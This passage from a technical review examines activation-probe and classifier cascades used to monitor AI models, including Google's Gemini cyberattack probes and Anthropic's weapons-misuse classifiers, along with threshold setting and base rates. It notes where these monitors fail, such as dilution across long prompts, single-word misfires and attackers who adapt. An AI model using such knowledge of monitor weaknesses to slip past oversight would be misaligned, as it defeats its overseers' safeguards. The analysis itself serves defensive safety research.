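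A cascade can also run inside a single probe. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) starts with a linear probe and stops if its probability is close to 0 or 1. Otherwise it adds a term for interactions between pairs of activations, then one for triples, and so on until the result is clear. On a large set of harmful and harmless prompts, this did about as well as always computing every term, while using only slightly more parameters on average than the linear probe. The method needs no other model, but all the terms use the same activations, so later terms can't add information missing from them.

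### Probes for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. These conversations may be legitimate. The score indicates how serious an error could be, so a system could use it to decide how carefully to check the answer.

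The probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B at layer 31 of 80. The team trained them on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six quite different sets of text, including medical transcripts and records of a model using software tools. The main design, an attention probe, gives each token a score and a weight and takes the weighted average. Mean AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models used as monitors, and the probes used about a millionth of the computation. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%.

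McKenzie's team also built a cascade, which sent the cases with scores closest to the median to a language model and averaged its score with the original. When the language model was a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, having it check 40% of cases worked as well as having it check all of them. No cascade beat the strongest monitor, a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama, but the best one performed nearly as well with much less computation.

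GPT-4o labelled the test data as well, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes, although human annotators mostly agreed with its labels. A single word could also mislead the probe, which classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the team removed the word "emergency".

### When bad cases are rare

Half the conversations in each of these test sets were high-stakes. In real use the share may be far smaller, and the same score then corresponds to a much lower probability. Suppose a monitor is calibrated on balanced test data and gives a case a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The starting odds in the test were even, so the evidence in the case multiplied them by 9. If only one case in 1,000 is high-stakes in real use, the starting odds are 1 to 999, and the same evidence raises them to 9 to 999, a probability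 of about 0.9%.

With π for the share of bad cases and ℓ for log odds, the correction is

$$\ell(q_{\text{use}})=\ell(q_{\text{test}})-\ell(\pi_{\text{test}})+\ell(\pi_{\text{use}})$$

The table gives the corrected probability for four scores.

| Score on balanced test data | 1 bad case in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
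| 0.99 | 50% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 1% |

The correction assumes that the bad cases in deployment are like those in the test, and that the good cases are too. It shifts every score's log odds by the same amount, so the ranking and AUROC don't change. But a system has to correct the scores before comparing them with a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are high-stakes. At a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe would catch 43 of them and falsely flag 999 others, so about 4% of its alarms would be real, compared with about 5% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm affects a user directly, but that the probes can serve as the low-compute check in a cascade.

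Their routing rule would also fail when high-stakes conversations are rare. On balanced data, the cases near the median are the hardest for the probe to classify. If only one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, the cases near the median are typical ordinary conversations, and the rule would send them to the expensive monitor. A band based on corrected probabilities avoids this problem.

Setting a threshold for rare events also requires a lot of harmless test data. The six test sets contain about 3,200 low-stakes conversations, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means only about three false alarms.

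### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These prompts can be up to a million tokens long, but training on long prompts took 22 times the resources of training on short ones, so they looked for a probe design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

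A standard linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a harmful request inside a large body of code hardly affects the result. This probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. Using the highest score of any single token avoids the dilution but gives ordinary tokens many more chances to cause a false alarm. One such probe flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The team selected a design that computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This design missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones.

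To set the threshold, they minimised a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 5 for missed attacks. These weights reflect how often each error can occur as well as how harmful it is. If a share π of prompts are attacks, the expected cost per prompt is

$$\pi L\times\text{(share of attacks missed)}+(1-\pi)B\times\text{(share of harmless prompts flagged)}$$

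The chosen weights imply that (1 − π)B is ten times πL. A missed attack is therefore treated as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and about 10,000 times as bad if one in 100,000 is.

The selected probe had an error of 2.64% on the test data by a similar weighted measure, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a monitor. A cascade with two thresholds, which sent about 8% of cases to Flash, had a lower error than either. The team also reports that a cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The cost formula implies that this cascade would have escalated about 2% of prompts, if those prompts were of average length. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence that a cascade matches Flash with far less computation is stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate.

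Google has used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

In Google's cascade, a high enough probe score can flag a prompt without a further check. Anthropic uses its probe only to decide when to run a larger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system, which detects conversations that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

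Anthropic's previous system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Some harmful answers look innocent without the prompt, so the team switched to a classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. This made the system harder to defeat but increased the compute it used by half. To reduce compute, the team built a cascade by putting a smaller classifier in front of the main one. They later replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, which reduced compute further.

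In the final version, the probe reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the conversation goes to a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides based on a weighted average of the two log-odds scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. A false alarm from the probe usually wastes only some computation, so the threshold can be low enough to escalate many harmless conversations.

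The table compares four versions. A serious failure is an attack in which a tester got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative computation | Serious failures per 1,000 test attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
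| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic, for an average of 0.43 C<sub>2</sub>. The probe uses almost no compute and escalated 5.5%, for an average of 0.055 C<sub>2</sub>. Under the formula, switching to the probe should cut compute by a factor of 7.9, which matches the reported figures.

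The evidence that the probe also made the system harder to defeat is weaker. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts against the final version and five in 569,000 against the version with two classifiers. With so few failures, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The probe needed a special training method because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the system has to act during it. Suppose half of all exchanges with a certain innocent opening later turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout that opening. The team instead averaged the log odds over 16 tokens at a time and gave each position t a weight based on that average z̄<sub>t</sub>:

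$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

A position with log odds of 3 counts about 148 times as much as one with log odds of −2, so innocent openings have little influence on training, while a confident false alarm incurs a large penalty. The score works better for deciding when to intervene, but it is no longer a calibrated probability that the exchange will turn harmful. The probe also fits only one model version, so Anthropic would have to retest it after an update.

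### Why the probe was a better partner

Cunningham and colleagues tested pairs of monitors on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to defeat the safeguards. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku-based classifier's score stopped far more attacks than either did alone. Averaging the scores of the Haiku-based classifier and a smaller classifier helped only modestly, although that pair cost more to run.

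They attribute the difference to correlation. The probe's ranking of the exchanges was less similar to the Haiku-based classifier's than the two classifiers' rankings were to each other. Under the formula for the effective number of independent judges, two monitors whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 count as 1.05 independent monitors, while two with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.33.

Both classifiers work from the text, whereas the probe uses the monitored model's activations, which may contain different information.

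The explanation is plausible, but the team measured the correlation between scores, not between errors. Two excellent monitors would also have highly correlated scores, because both would be right. The improvement from averaging is more direct evidence. The team chose the weights on the test data, which favours the combinations, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and classifier. McKenzie's team also found that averaging a probe with a language model improved on the probe, even when the language model was the weaker monitor.

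Averaging understates the combined strength of independent evidence, as the pooling formula shows, but this does little harm here because a developer can set the threshold on the averaged score afterwards.

### Stated confidence from models as judges

Developers also use language models to judge other models' outputs, for example to check whether a summary is faithful to its source. The G-Eval method asks the judge for a rating and averages the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. Hsiao compared G-Eval with asking the judge for a true-or-false verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. The full version of the verdict prompt also warned the judge that it had been overconfident in the past and asked it to argue both sides before deciding.

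On expert-rated summaries, stated confidence agreed better with the experts with each newer GPT model, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, while G-Eval's agreement fluctuated. Hsiao also measured how much agreement fell on subjective criteria, such as whether a summary covers what is relevant. It fell less for G-Eval on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and less for stated confidence on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The result for the newer models contradicts the usual advice to prefer log-probabilities, but the comparison covers only two models from each generation. The methods also use different prompts, so some of the advantage may come from the prompt rather than the type of score.

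In a further test, ten models judged whether 2,700 claims were supported by source documents. The full prompt lowered the calibration error of all ten, for example from 12.7% to 9.1% for GPT-5.4. The warning alone lowered GPT-5.4's error to 7.1%, so adding the instruction to argue both sides made its calibration worse than the warning alone did. On average, the full prompt reduced accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for the five older models and raised it by 0.7 points for the five newer models.

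Hsiao also introduced the Oracle–Prediction Gap, which measures what a yes-or-no verdict discards. The gap is the best balanced accuracy that any threshold on the confidence could achieve, minus the balanced accuracy of the judge's verdicts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on true claims and the accuracy on false ones.

Suppose a judge assesses 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims, and answers "true" whenever its probability is above 0.5:

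| Judge's probability that the claim is supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 50 |

Its verdicts are right on 95% of the supported claims and 50% of the unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 72.5%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 changes these figures to 80% and 90%, which increases balanced accuracy by 12.5 percentage points to 85%.

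With the full prompt, the gap shrank towards zero on the newer models. Their confidence scores can still be useful, because the gap gives both kinds of error equal weight, and a reviewer who considers unsupported claims ten times as harmful as the other kind of error would need a different threshold.

### When the next check is a person

People can check only a small fraction of what automatic monitors flag. At the rates in Anthropic's trial, a service with a million exchanges a day would escalate 55,000 to the classifier and refuse 500. People might be able to review the refusals, but not all the escalations.

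*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a cascade of a small model, a large model and a human expert for multiple-choice questions. The small model answers first, and a language model then uses the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. A statistical model fitted to 100 labelled answers converts this estimate into a calibrated confidence, with a standard deviation that reflects how uncertain the confidence is.

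If the standard deviation is too high, the system sends the question to the expert. Otherwise, it accepts the small model's answer if its confidence is high enough, and asks the large model if it isn't. The large model's answer is final unless its standard deviation is too high, in which case the expert answers.

They chose the thresholds to minimise a total risk:

$$R=P(\text{error without expert})+\lambda_c\,E[\text{computing cost}]+\lambda_a\,P(\text{expert answers})$$

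They set λ<sub>a</sub> to 0.1, so an error counts as much as ten questions to the expert. They measure computing as the model's size in billions of parameters times the number of tokens, with output tokens counted five times, and weight it by λ<sub>c</sub> = 0.00001. An 8-billion-parameter model that reads 250 tokens and writes 200 therefore adds 8 × 1,250 × 0.00001 = 0.1, the same as asking the expert. A pharmacist's time would cost a hospital much more than such a model call, so the hospital would need different weights.

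Under the pharmacist's review rule, these weights would send every answer with a confidence below 0.9 to the expert. The system instead decides by the standard deviation, so it could return a large model's answer with a confidence of only 0.6 if the calibration at that confidence was precise.

The main test used Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Over 1,000 questions, the cascade accumulated less risk than either model paired with the expert on three of four question sets, all except MedQA, which contains US medical board questions. On both medical sets, using confidence to choose which questions went to the large model gave no clear benefit for its cost, so a hospital could not assume such a cascade would help.

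The expert in these tests was simulated and always gave the correct answer, whereas a real pharmacist would sometimes be wrong. The system also learned only from questions it had sent to the expert, so it could not detect when it had accepted a confident but wrong answer. Sending the expert a random sample of accepted answers would reveal some of these errors.

### Who should set the threshold?

A threshold combines a belief about the case with a judgment about the costs of error. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested whether small models can keep the two apart. Suppose acting unnecessarily costs c<sub>FP</sub> and failing to act when necessary costs c<sub>FN</sub>. With a probability p that action is needed, acting costs (1 − p)c<sub>FP</sub> on average and not acting costs p c<sub>FN</sub>. Acting is the better choice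 when p is above

$$p^*=\frac{c_{\text{FP}}}{c_{\text{FP}}+c_{\text{FN}}}$$

In one of their cases, a college has to decide whether to offer support to a student who might drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a preventable dropout costs 1,000, so the college should offer support if the probability of dropping out is above 9.1%.

The team tested six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on 200 cases from 20 areas, including finance and medicine. They asked each model for a probability based on the evidence alone. In a separate conversation, they added the costs and asked for a probability and an action. The costs should not affect the probability, but adding them shifted it by 16 to 24 percentage points on average, after allowing for random variation. Between a quarter and a half of the actions also contradicted the probability given in the same reply.

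Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to repeat their original probability and choose the action it implied. In models trained to give short answers, the unwanted shift fell to between 2 and 12 points. Three of the larger models, trained to write out the calculation, chose the wrong action in fewer than 2% of cases when the costs appeared in a familiar form. The models did worse when the form was unfamiliar, and the short-answer models still contradicted their own probabilities in 16% to 43% of decisions with the least familiar forms.

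The researchers also replaced one or both costs in some cases with irrelevant details. The right response was then to give a probability, name any missing cost and decline to choose. When asked for a short answer, models correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in 11% to 43% of cases before training and 85% to 99.7% after.

These tests measure whether a model's actions follow from its beliefs, not whether the beliefs are accurate. A model that is consistently wrong about dropout risk could get a perfect score. The models tested were also all small, so the failure rates may not apply to frontier models.

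Even so, the results add to the evidence from GPT-4o's abstentions that an ordinary program should apply the threshold. The model should only estimate the probability, and it should do so before it sees the costs. The program needs no training and won't make mistakes when the costs appear in an unfamiliar form. A model can help by extracting the costs from a written policy or pointing out any that are missing.

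Whoever is accountable for the harm should decide how much weight to give missed errors and false alarms. For antibiotic doses, that is the hospital, which knows how busy its pharmacists are and is responsible for its patients. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know how serious either kind of error would be there. For help with weapons or cyberattacks, most of the harm would fall on people other than the developer and the customer, so a customer who set the threshold would have a reason to set it too leniently. The developer is better placed to set it, but it also has a reason to be lenient, because it loses business when its model refuses harmless requests. This is an argument for outside review.

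Reviewers would need to know more than the threshold. In most of its tests, Anthropic set the thresholds so that a classifier refused 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. That limits the inconvenience to users but doesn't establish how harmful a missed case would have to be to justify that inconvenience. A reviewer could learn more about this from Google's published weights, but would also need an estimate of how many prompts are attacks.
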